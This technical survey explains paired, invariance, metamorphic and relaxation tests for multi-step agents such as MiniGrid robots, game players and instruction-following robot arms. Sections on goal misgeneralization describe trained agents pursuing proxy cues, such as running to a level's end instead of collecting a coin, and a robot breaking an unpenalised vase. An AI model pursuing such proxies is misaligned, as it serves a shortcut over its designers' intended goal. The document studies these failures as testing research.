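# Minimal-pair and invariance testing for agents that act over many steps

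## Agents, episodes and tests built from paired cases

A paired test runs a system on two cases that differ in one feature and compares its behaviour. The behaviour should change in a way the tester can state beforehand if the feature matters to the task, and stay the same if it does not. Linguists have used such pairs since at least the 1940s, and software engineers since the 1990s. Researchers now apply the method to agents, meaning programs that take many actions in succession, such as game players, robots, and language models that operate a browser or a code editor.

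### Agents and episodes

At each step, an agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state, which is its full condition at that moment. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the total reward of an episode is its return. For a language-model agent on a benchmark, success or score on a task serves as the return.

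The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, define it by four objects: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Because transitions are probabilistic, a policy has an expected return as well as a return for each episode. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return as V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

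The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes observations from the agent's internal state, which the agent updates with each new observation and feeds to its policy. Many treatments assume for simplicity that the observation reveals everything, so that the world's state, the observation and the agent's internal state coincide. This assumption often fails. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a task in which an agent must open a red door before a blue one. The agent cannot see the door behind it, so it has to remember whether it has already opened that door. Anyone who edits such an environment has to account for the agent's memory as well as what it currently observes.

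### A robot, a key and a door

The DoorKey task in MiniGrid, an open-source library of small grid worlds, is a convenient example. In the version that *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes, a wall with one door divides a 16-by-16 grid into two rooms. The key is in the left room and the goal is in the right, so the robot has to pick up the key, unlock the door and travel to the goal. Walls are grey by default, and a key can unlock a door of its own colour, as *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) explains. This example adds a box in the left room, on the shortest path from the robot's start to the key.

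The robot gets no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the only reward comes at the goal and equals 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t is the number of steps taken and t_max the limit. A robot that arrives in a tenth of the permitted steps gets 0.91, one that takes half gets 0.55, and one that never arrives gets 0. Success also depends on taking the right action in a few states. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the pick-up action has an effect only in the very few states where the robot stands correctly in front of the key, and that the door-opening action works in a single state.

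### What the return leaves out

The return is one number for a whole episode, so policies that respond to different things can earn the same return. Suppose the key was in the lower left corner in every training episode. One policy might steer towards the key wherever it is, while another might steer towards the lower left corner and try to pick something up there. Both policies take the same action at every step on the training grids and earn the same return, so running more episodes on those grids would not distinguish them. The corner is a shortcut, a cue that predicted success in training but is not what the task is about. If the key is moved to another cell, the corner-seeking robot picks up nothing, the door stays locked, and the return is 0.

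Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this ambiguity exactly. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal, and they call a level (one layout of the environment) non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such levels never penalises pursuit of the proxy. Adding a few distinguishing levels may not be enough to prevent the failure. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that ignores the key loses at most 1 on each grid where the key has moved. If one training grid in a hundred has a moved key, the policy's average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible, and a training procedure that stops within 0.01 of the best may stop there. This proves that the failure can happen but does not establish how often it does.

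Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. In this game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. Moving the coin did not by itself show whether the agents had learned to move right or to move towards the tall wall at the end, since both would produce the same run. Further experiments favoured "move right".

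Even a close look at behaviour, rather than at the score, may not be enough, because policies that behave identically on one task can behave differently on a slightly different one. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal driver in a simulated taxi task with five jobs. They then compared the policies exactly, using a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach. Of the 100 policies, 82 completed all five jobs with certainty and behaved identically. Yet these networks differed in which inputs most affected their outputs, with fuel ranked above the taxi's horizontal position in some and below it in others. When Gross and colleagues raised the number of jobs to seven, five of the 82 policies finished with probabilities of 1.0, 0.94, 0.176, 0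 and 0. The experiment does not tie any particular ranking to any particular failure, and the rankings measure sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, which is weaker evidence than an actual edit.

### Minimal pairs in language

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in a single sound and have different meanings. "Pat" and "bat", for example, show that p and b are distinct units of sound in English. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites the linguist Kenneth Pike's 1946 work for the term. In AI testing, the term has a broader sense and means two cases that differ in only one feature.

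The paired cases used to test language models were at first sentences. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes a pair if it assigns the higher probability to the acceptable sentence. GPT-2, the strongest model tested, passed 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. Its scores varied widely across types of grammatical rule. It scored 99.6% on matching words like "themselves" to their antecedents, but 70.6% on the rules about which phrases a question word can be moved out of.

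*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the template-generated sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammatical contrast. That seems to justify the comparison within each pair, but it does not make the pairs representative of what people write.

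Gardner and colleagues started instead from existing test questions. Experts made small edits to each question, usually to change the correct answer, and grouped the edited versions with the original as a contrast set. Their measure, contrast consistency, counts a set as passed only if the model answers every question in it correctly. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading model of the day scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and its consistency was 39%. On four other datasets, the researchers took the tests themselves and scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited questions, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder.

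The most revealing case was a grammar parser that scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but had a consistency of only 17.3% on the contrast sets. The parser had to decide what a phrase attaches to, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". With only two reasonable choices, a score that low means the parser almost always kept the same attachment whatever the phrase contained.

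*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a testing method whose terms are still in use. It defines an invariance test as one in which the edit should leave the output unchanged, and a directional test as one in which the output should change in a stated way. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied both to commercial programs that rate the sentiment of text. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines should not alter the sentiment, but it changed the rating from Google's program in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, but Google's program failed this test 34.6% of the time and Microsoft's failed 0.8% of the time.

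### Tests without a known right answer

CheckList's invariance and directional tests compare two outputs with each other, so they do not need an expert to supply the correct answer to every edited question, as a contrast set does. Ribeiro and colleagues took this idea from software engineering, where it addresses the oracle problem. Many programs have no practical oracle, meaning a way to decide whether a test was passed.

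Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate the problem with a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, checking that no shorter path exists is about as hard as finding the path. But if the links work in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program both ways and compare the answers. The tester can also take any point v on the returned path and ask for the distances from x to v and from v to y, which must add up to the original answer. Chen and colleagues planted an error in such a program, a line that overwrote the recorded distance to a point when it should have kept the smaller of two values. For the journey from c to a, the faulty program gave 34, an answer that would be hard to check in a large network. Running the program on the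 reverse journey and the two partial ones exposed the error.

Rules of this kind are called metamorphic relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines them formally. Let f: X → Y be the function that the program should compute. A metamorphic relation is a relation R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2, that must hold between the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The tester picks some of the inputs freely, called source inputs, and constructs the others, called follow-up inputs, from the source inputs and sometimes from their outputs, as with the point v above. For the two-way journey, n is 2, the inputs are (x, y) and (y, x) on the same network, and the relation is that the two distances are equal.

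The relation is a necessary condition of correctness, so a violation shows a fault even when nobody knows which output is wrong. Satisfying the relation does not prove that a program is correct, since one that answered 0 to every query would pass both distance checks. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in contrast sets, which can show that a model is wrong near a test question but cannot confirm that it is right.

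Even a violation indicates a fault only if the tested relation must hold for every correct system. In a network with one-way streets, for example, the distance from A to B need not equal the distance from B to A. The problem is worse with language. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models. The research group examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine faults. In other cases, a paraphrase had changed the meaning, or two different outputs were both acceptable.

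### Paired cases for an agent

For an agent, an edit is a deliberate change to one feature of a state, an observation, an instruction or an environment. Three edits to the robot's grid illustrate three kinds of test. Painting a wall blue makes an invariance test, because the wall still blocks the same cells and the robot should act as before. Painting the door blue would not make an invariance test, because the key has to match the door. Moving the key makes a directional test, in which the robot should head for the key's new cell. Removing the box is a relaxation, an edit that can only make a task easier. Every route that was open is still open, so the best achievable return cannot fall. A tester can state these expectations without knowing the best action at any step.

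The comparison is harder to carry out for an agent than for a sentiment program, because an agent's later inputs depend on its own actions. A tester can write both tweets in full for a sentiment program, but can set up only the beginning of an agent's episode. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) describes how each action produces a reward and changes the state of the environment, and how the agent's next observation comes from that changed state.

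Suppose the robot goes straight on at step 5 when the wall is grey but turns left when it is blue. At step 6 the two runs differ in the robot's direction and the cells it sees, as well as in the wall's colour. Its position soon differs too, and the runs can keep diverging for the rest of the episode. If the robots act differently at step 40, the cause may be the wall's colour, a sensible response by each robot to its new situation, or chance, since two runs of the same policy can diverge without any edit. The situations at step 40 are no longer a minimal pair, although the starting states were. Mazouni and colleagues observed in 2023 that most work on verifying neural networks still examined single calls, such as the classification of one image, and so did not consider the sequence of decisions that a policy makes.

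## Deciding how behaviour should respond to a change

A tester who paints a wall blue and expects a robot to behave as before is claiming that wall colour does not affect what the robot can achieve or how. If the input is a tweet, a competent reader can usually check such a claim by reading both versions. For an agent, the claim covers everything that could follow from the edited state, so it needs an argument about the whole decision process. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning developed most of these arguments to shrink large problems by treating some states as the same.

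### States that behave alike

The strictest justification is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, take the definition from earlier work by Givan, Dean and Greig. A way of sorting states into classes is a bisimulation if any two states s and s′ in the same class satisfy

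r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a), for every action a and every class C,

where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s into any state of class C.

For the blue wall, each state of the grey grid matches the state of the blue grid that has the robot, key, box and door in the same places. Every action takes matched states to matched states and earns the same reward in both grids, so both conditions hold. Repainting a yellow door blue fails the same check if the key is yellow, because the unlocking action opens the door in the original grid but does nothing in the repainted one.

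A computer can find the classes for a small, fully known problem. It starts with all states in one class, splits any class whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching other classes, and repeats until nothing splits. The running time grows with the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. In a larger environment, the tester has to reason from the rules instead, for example by checking that only the simulator's drawing code reads the wall's colour.

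Exact equality is a fragile requirement. Ferns and colleagues give the example of two states that differ only in their chances, p and q, of leading to a rewarding state. The two are bisimilar only if p equals q exactly, although a tiny difference would hardly matter to anyone. Their remedy is a distance between states:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ c_R |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c_T T_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ]

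Here T_d is the smallest total of probability moved times distance d needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Since d appears on both sides, the computation starts with all distances at zero and reapplies the formula until they settle. The constants c_R and c_T weight rewards against transitions and add up to at most 1. The optimal value V*(s) is the best expected return that any policy can achieve from s. Ferns and colleagues prove that c_R |V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) as long as c_T is at least the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.95, c_T = 0.95 and c_R = 0.05, a distance of 0.001 guarantees that the optimal values differ by at most 0.02. A tester who makes one floor tile slightly more slippery can therefore allow a small change in return.

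### Features that matter to some decisions and not others

Bisimulation asks for more than many tests need. Walsh, Li and Littman (2006), in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five ways of grouping states that they had set out in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). The finest preserves rewards and transitions, as bisimulation does, and the next preserves the value of each action under every policy. The other three depend only on optimal behaviour. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A grouping φ preserves optimal action values if

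φ(s) = φ(s′) implies Q*(s, a) = Q*(s′, a) for every action a.

A coarser grouping keeps only the best action and its value, and the coarsest keeps only the best action.

A small grid world in the same paper illustrates why these differences matter for testing. Each state has a position (X and Y), a colour number and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can raise the counter for a fixed penalty of 1, or raise the colour number for a penalty of 1 plus its current value. A grouping that preserves all optimal action values must distinguish states by colour, X and Y. One that preserves the best action and its value must distinguish them by X and Y, and one that preserves only the best action must distinguish them by X alone.

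So an edit to the counter should affect nothing. An edit to the colour changes how bad a bad action is, but not the best action or the best return. An edit to Y changes the return but not the best action, so a tester can compare the agent's choice at a single step but not its return. A tester who expected equal returns would report a fault in a perfect policy. Walsh and colleagues also report that solving the grouped problem gives an optimal policy for the original one under every grouping except the coarsest, which can lead to a worse policy. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this property optimal policy equivalence.

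These equalities can also be relaxed to hold within a tolerance. Exact abstractions don't help when no two situations are exactly alike, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies approximate ones. Suppose each action's optimal value differs by at most ε between two states. Then an action that is best in one state falls short of the best in the other by at most 2ε, because its own value may be ε lower there and another action's ε higher.

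### Symmetries, where the action must change too

If a tester reflects the whole grid in a mirror, the robot should not repeat its old actions. Ravindran and Barto (2003), in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, describe the correct response with a homomorphism, a mapping from one decision process to another that preserves its dynamics. (The S in SMDP stands for "semi" and refers to a variant in which actions can take several time steps.) The mapping has a function f that translates states and, for each state s, a function g_s that translates the actions available there. For ordinary Markov decision processes, the conditions are

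P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″), summed over all s″ with f(s″) = f(s′), and

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).

Their example is a square grid that is symmetric about its diagonal from north-east to south-west. Cells A and B are mirror images, and going east from A is equivalent to going north from B, because both moves lead one step closer to the goal and end in cells that are also mirror images. State-action pairs that the mapping sends to the same pair have the same optimal value, so Q*(A, east) = Q*(B, north). If the mapping did not translate actions, no two cells of this grid would count as equivalent.

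The right translation depends on how the environment defines its actions. The DoorKey robot turns left, turns right or moves forward, so a reflection swaps the two turns and leaves "forward" unchanged. A quarter turn of the entire grid, robot included, needs no translation. For a robot whose actions are "north" and "east", the same quarter turn would change every move.

Lopez-Miguel (2026), in the talk *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, gives a simple case of the same reasoning. A program learns the rule "if there is food to the south, go south" from a trained agent's behaviour, and domain knowledge then extends the rule to east and west. The method, which *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* calls LEGIBLE, makes the policy follow the extended rule and measures performance. It treats the policy's original departure from the rule as a weakness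 only if performance improves.

### Several actions can be equally good

One good reason to judge an agent by its performance is that a problem may have many optimal policies but has only one optimal value function, as Ferns and colleagues note. On the diagonal of Ravindran and Barto's grid, for example, going north and going east are equally good. Each diagonal cell is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rule requires an agent that goes north there to also go east there. A policy that always picks the same action in the same state can't satisfy this rule, even if the policy is optimal.

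The remedy is to score the loss in value instead of the change in action. The loss from a single action is

ℓ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

which is zero for every optimal action, however many there are. The loss of a whole policy from state s is V*(s) − V^π(s), where V^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from that state. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, call a state a bug in the policy whenever this gap is not zero.

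They define a bug by the gap over the whole run because a sequence of blameless actions can add up to a failure. Suppose that in each of two states an agent can either step to the goal or step to the other state, and that the score counts only whether it ever arrives. Stepping to the other state loses nothing, since the goal is still one step away. A policy that does this in both states goes back and forth for ever. If there is a discount below 1, the problem disappears, because delay then has a price and the losses from single actions account for the whole:

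V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ ℓ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

In a version of the key-and-door grid with a simpler reward, the robot gets 1 for opening the door, which ends the episode, and each step, including the last, multiplies the reward by 0.95. The box stands in the robot's way, but the robot can pass it on either side and open the door in 8 steps, so each route is worth 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.663. If the robot passes on the left when the wall is grey and on the right when it is blue, it fails a test that requires identical actions. But the loss from the switch is 0, so the switch is not a fault. It does show that wall colour influences the policy, which is useful to know if the aim is to find out what the network responds to, but it doesn't show that the influence is harmful.

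### Easier tasks and the old route

Measuring the loss in value requires knowing the optimal value. Finding that value means solving the task, but people train policies mostly for tasks they cannot solve exactly. A relaxation avoids this problem.

Suppose the tester removes the box, and the robot, which needed 8 steps before, now wanders and takes 12. Its run is worth 0.95¹² ≈ 0.540. The old 8-step route is still open, so the best possible value is at least 0.663, and the robot has lost at least 0.123. This is a fault. Perhaps a 6-step route through the box's old cell now exists, worth 0.735, in which case the true loss is 0.195. The tester does not need to find out. In symbols, with s the original state and t the relaxed one,

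V*(t) ≥ V*(s) ≥ V^π(s) > V^π(t).

The first inequality holds by the definition of a relaxation, the second holds for any policy, and the tester observed the last. Together they imply that V^π(t) is strictly less than V*(t).

Steinmetz and colleagues prove in general that if anyone knows a plan that does better than the policy from some state, the difference is a lower bound on the policy's loss there. They also show that optimistic estimates, which are never worse than the true optimum, cannot establish a fault by themselves. For example, knowing that a robot needs at least 5 steps to reach a door does not show that a 12-step run is wasteful, because there may be no shorter route.

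The argument works in only one direction. If the robot takes 8 steps after the box is gone, we can't judge the robot from the comparison, even if a 6-step route exists and the robot loses 0.072 by not taking it.

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* by Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) introduced relaxations as test oracles for policies. It defines state t as a relaxation of state s if, for every policy that starts from s, some policy that starts from t succeeds under every random seed for which the first one succeeds. (A seed is the number that fixes a simulator's random choices.) One example is a car on a two-lane highway. If some of the traffic is removed, the driver can repeat the decisions that were safe before, so a policy that crashes more often on the emptier road has a fault. Extra fuel and later deadlines also make tasks easier, and recognising this takes little knowledge of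 the task. Eniser and colleagues recommend small edits. A policy that handles heavy traffic is unlikely to crash on an empty road, so removing every car would seldom reveal a fault.

The tester still has to check that the edit removes only a difficulty. If the robot could climb on the box to reach a high shelf, taking the box away would also remove a way to reach the shelf.

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, add a margin to the comparison. Let h*(s) be the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from s, and c(s) the cost that the policy incurs. They compute a function D with

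D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t),

so that D says by how much, at least, t is easier than s. If c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t), then t is a fault. When D is positive, the policy has to do better on t by that amount, and merely matching its earlier cost is already a fault. When D is negative, t may be harder than s, but only by a limited amount. Suppose the tester adds a box instead of removing one, and knows a way round it that costs two extra steps. A robot that took 8 steps before should then need at most 10. If it takes 12, it has a fault, although the edit made the task harder. For planning problems with a finite set of variables, a program can work out D from the description of the task, so nobody has to design the relaxations by hand.

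### What the agent has seen

The comparisons so far assume the agent sees the whole state. An agent with a limited view chooses each action based on its history of observations and actions. While the edited feature stays out of view and affects nothing in view, the edit changes neither this history nor the policy's action probabilities. For example, if the tester moves the key to a cell behind the robot, the robot cannot respond until it turns round. A test that required it to head for the new cell at once would fail every possible policy. If the actions differ before the edit comes into view, the cause is chance or a leak, such as a status message that mentions the key's position.

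Judging an agent's response to a change is harder when the agent relies on memory. Suppose the robot has seen the key in the lower left corner and the tester moves it while the robot is looking elsewhere. Going to the corner now wastes steps, but it is the right choice given what the robot has observed. The optimal value in the loss formula should therefore be the best value that an agent with the same observations could achieve.

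Theorists handle this with belief states, which are probability distributions over the states the agent might be in. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that, given a fixed initial belief, each belief state corresponds to a history. They extend bisimulation to belief states in two ways and show that the weaker definition can count two starting states as equivalent even though they produce different sequences of signals. In their example, both starting states produce signal 1 or signal 2 with equal probability, and then signal 3 or signal 4, but signal 3 always follows 1 from one start and always follows 2 from the other.

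The same thing could happen in a test where a lamp shows red or green before the robot chooses a corridor. If the edit reverses what the colours mean, each colour still appears half the time, and the best achievable return is unchanged for a robot that knows the current meanings. But the right response to green is now the opposite, so a robot that cannot learn about the reversal will get it wrong without being at fault.

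When the robot has a limited view, a relaxation can also make the task harder. The robot may have used the box as a landmark to recognise its position. Removing the box leaves every old route open, but the robot may no longer be able to tell which one to take.

### Luck

On a slippery floor, a 12-step run may be the old 8-step route with four slips. The inequalities above compare expected values, so one unlucky run after an edit can't show that they fail. The tester has to estimate both averages from repeated runs and account for the noise in the estimates. Castro and colleagues also require bisimilar states to have the same distribution of rewards, not only the same average. Under this requirement, a cell that always gives a reward of 1 differs from a cell that gives 0 or 2 with equal chance. The difference matters to a tester who worries about rare bad outcomes as well as the expected return.

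Fixing the random seed requires fewer runs, because each policy then has exactly one run from each state. Eniser and colleagues call a failed run a seed-bug if another policy would have succeeded with the same seed. They point out that a seed-bug need not be a real fault. For example, suppose chance blocks the left corridor in 10% of episodes and the right one in 30%, and the robot has to choose before it can see which is blocked. Always going left is the best policy, but it still fails on some seeds where going right would have worked, and each of those runs is a seed-bug. In the three games that Eniser and colleagues tested, most states with seed-bugs were genuine faults, so fixing seeds is a reasonable way to find candidates.

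### The reward and what the designer wanted

Every verdict so far depends on how we measure success, and changing the measure can reverse it. The 12-step run after the box is removed is a fault because the discount makes later success worth less. If only opening the door matters, both runs are worth 1 and the 12-step run is not a fault.

Steinmetz and colleagues therefore separate the testing objective from the training objective. A driving policy may be trained on a reward that combines safety with travel time, and nobody expects it to be optimal for that combined reward. It still makes sense to test the policy only for avoidable crashes, because it is required to avoid them but not to make the journey fast.

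The more serious gap is between the reward and what the designer wants. Suppose the robot breaks a vase on one of the two 8-step routes. The reward counts only the door, so both routes are worth 0.663, and a robot that switches to the route with the vase has a loss of zero. Bisimulation also ignores this difference. If the vase affects neither the reward nor the robot's movements, a state with the vase intact is bisimilar to one with it broken, and the formal argument supports an invariance test that the designer would reject. The tester can fix this by adding a penalty to the testing objective. If a broken vase reduces the value of a run by 0.2, the route with the vase is worth 0.463 and switching to it is a fault. But someone has to think of the vase first, because the penalty can't be derived from the training reward.

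### Rules about the agent's own estimates

Some agents explicitly calculate what their actions are worth, so a tester can state expectations about those numbers as well as about behaviour. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) adapted CheckList to agents that plan by searching a tree of possible futures, and called the result C4RL. The tester writes query rules for patterns that should never or rarely appear in the agent's reasoning. The system stores the search trees in a database and returns every match as a possible flaw.

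A rule can state which of two actions should have the higher value. For instance, when the DoorKey robot faces the key with empty hands, it should rate picking up the key above turning away. Writing such a rule requires knowing only which value is larger, not the correct values themselves. The relaxation argument gives more rules of this kind, since removing a box should not lower an agent's estimate of the best achievable value.

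Lam and colleagues tried the method on Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that send troops along two lanes towards the enemy's base. The agent predicts the state of the game 30 seconds ahead and the probability of winning. Some rules apply to a single predicted state. For example, troops of a given type can't exist without a building to produce them. Others apply to a transition between states, such as the rule that a base can never regain health. Symmetry rules pair a real state with an edited copy. If the tester swaps the two lanes, the agent's predictions should swap too.

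The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against several opponents. Its developers examined the search trees from one game that it lost, which contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the enemy's top base gained more than five points of health. Another rule flagged 663 predicted states with a troop type called immortals on the field and no building to produce them, 611 of them at the last decision before the defeat. The developers suspected that the agent had too little experience of immortals, which it rarely bought. They counted these false predictions but did not check how many of the agent's purchases would have been different with correct ones. The method also requires search trees that people can read, so it does not apply to agents such as MuZero, which plan with learned internal representations.

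The study also measured how often testers' expectations are wrong. Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning, but had never seen the game, wrote 126 rules after a half-hour tutorial. Lam and colleagues judged 98 of them sound, meaning they follow from the game's rules. Another 12 described things that usually hold, so a match with one of them deserves a closer look. The remaining 16, about one in eight, rested on a misunderstanding of the game, so a match with one of them would not be evidence against the agent.

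## Making a change and checking that only one feature moved

A tester who moves a key and expects a robot to go to its new location is assuming that nothing else changed. If the key now blocks the only way to the door, the robot's failure isn't evidence that it ignores keys. After making an edit, the tester therefore has to check what else it changed.

### Setting variables and searching for edits

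The simplest method is to pause the simulator and overwrite a variable, such as the key's coordinates. The tester then knows which value changed, but variables depend on one another. The key occupies a cell, so moving it opens one cell and blocks another. If the robot is carrying the key, putting a key on the floor creates a second one unless the tester also empties the robot's hands.

Editing by hand covers only the features that the tester thinks of. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, let a program search for edits instead. Their method applies to environments whose states are lists of separate variables, or factors, and to policies that always choose the same action in the same state. It measures the size of an edit by

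d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over numerical factors + the number of categorical factors that differ.

Moving the key three columns and repainting the door is an edit of size 4. The user's choice of factors affects which edits count as small. Elashkin and Grumberg treat direction as a category, so giving a robot a half turn or a quarter turn is an edit of size 1.

The search starts from a state s₀ in which the agent takes action a₀, and keeps a queue of states to examine. It runs the policy on each state in the queue. If the action is a₀, the search adds the state to the "robustness region" and puts its unvisited neighbours, the states one unit away, at the back of the queue. If the action is different, it records the state as a counterfactual and does not search beyond it. Because the search examines nearer states first, the first counterfactuals it finds differ from s₀ by the smallest edits that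 change the action. A faster version stops once it has found all of these. The full version maps the whole connected region in which the action stays the same, which can take too long in a large environment.

Elashkin and Grumberg tried the search on a taxi task at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi was next to its passenger and should have picked them up. The untrained network drove into a wall, and its region contained nine states with no obvious connection. The half-trained and fully trained networks both chose the pick-up, and their regions contained three states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. In another state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained network drove north, and its region contained only the original state. The fully trained network drove south, and its region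 contained 125 of the 500 states.

A small region can reflect either precision or confusion, and its size alone isn't enough to distinguish them. In an empty MiniGrid room, the researchers found one state where the action "forward" had a region of 16 states and another where it had a region of two. They call the second decision brittle. But moving a robot by one cell can change the best action, or change which of two equally good actions it takes. The tester still has to judge whether the policy should change its action where the search finds that it does.

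### Redrawing an image

When an agent sees only a screen image and the tester can't access the variables behind it, a generative model can draw an edited image. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) uses two networks to do this. The first compresses a game frame into 16 numbers and is trained to discard whatever would reveal the agent's action. The second redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes the parts of the frame linked to the action. The method chooses the new probabilities by looking for a small change to the agent's internal representation that makes the agent prefer a different action.

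Olson and colleagues tested whether these images help people find a fault that doesn't show in the score. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, one of which couldn't see the ship it controlled. The two agents had nearly equal average scores. Of 30 people, 17 identified the flawed agent after watching videos of both, and 27 did after studying edited frames. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's edited frames, because its position had no effect on what that agent did.

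The drawings are not always possible game states. In one frame from the game Seaquest, the model drew two submarines, although the player has only one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a Pac-Man frame, made with the same method, in which Ms Pac-Man is missing. Olson and colleagues also searched 25 million recorded frames for the one nearest to the original in which the agent acted differently. These real frames were always possible, but they were often far from the original, with many aliens added or removed. Among the 30 people who saw them, the number who identified the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14.

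Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat the problem as translating one type of image into another, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. Frames in which the agent goes left form one type, and frames in which it goes right form another. They train the network to produce images that look real, belong to the target type, and can be translated back into the original. The edited frames produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the earlier method. For one Pac-Man agent, 27% of pixel values changed, compared with 67% under the earlier method, though the average change was tiny in both. Even the better method often fails to produce the intended action, and it alters much more of the image than moving one ghost would.

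### Rewriting text

If an agent takes instructions in words, a language model can write the edits, but someone has to check that each rewrite has the intended meaning and that the agent can carry it out. Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*, did this for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They divided each instruction into five slots: the action, the object, its relation to the target, the target and any attribute such as colour. A language model proposed five paraphrases of each instruction and one edit to each slot. They then used fixed rules to accept a slot edit only if every object it mentioned was in the scene and the simulator supported the type of goal and could register the new goal. Of 200 proposed edits, 130 passed.

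These rules do not establish that the robot can physically reach the new goal. In results covering ten of the tasks, the strongest of eight training methods achieved 81% success with the original instructions. When one slot changed, its policy reached the new goal in only 31% of runs, and some of the failures may reflect a lack of skill. But the policy also completed the old task in 45% of runs. That is harder to attribute to a lack of skill, since being unable to do the new task does not explain why the policy did the old one.

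*AgentPerturb* (2026) gives a language model written rules for editing the plans and conversations that an agent receives. The model can drop an essential step from a plan, introduce an error such as a wrong argument name, or add at least 300 words of unrelated material. When it pads a conversation, it has to keep every fact relevant to the task. The benchmark tasks came with no earlier conversation, so the model invents one and then edits it. The right baseline is therefore the invented conversation before the edit, because comparing the edited version with the bare task would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of having a conversation at all.

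### Checking the edit

A tester can interpret the result of an edit only after checking that the edited state is reachable, the task is still solvable, no other feature changed, the agent can perceive the change, and any added difficulty has been accounted for.

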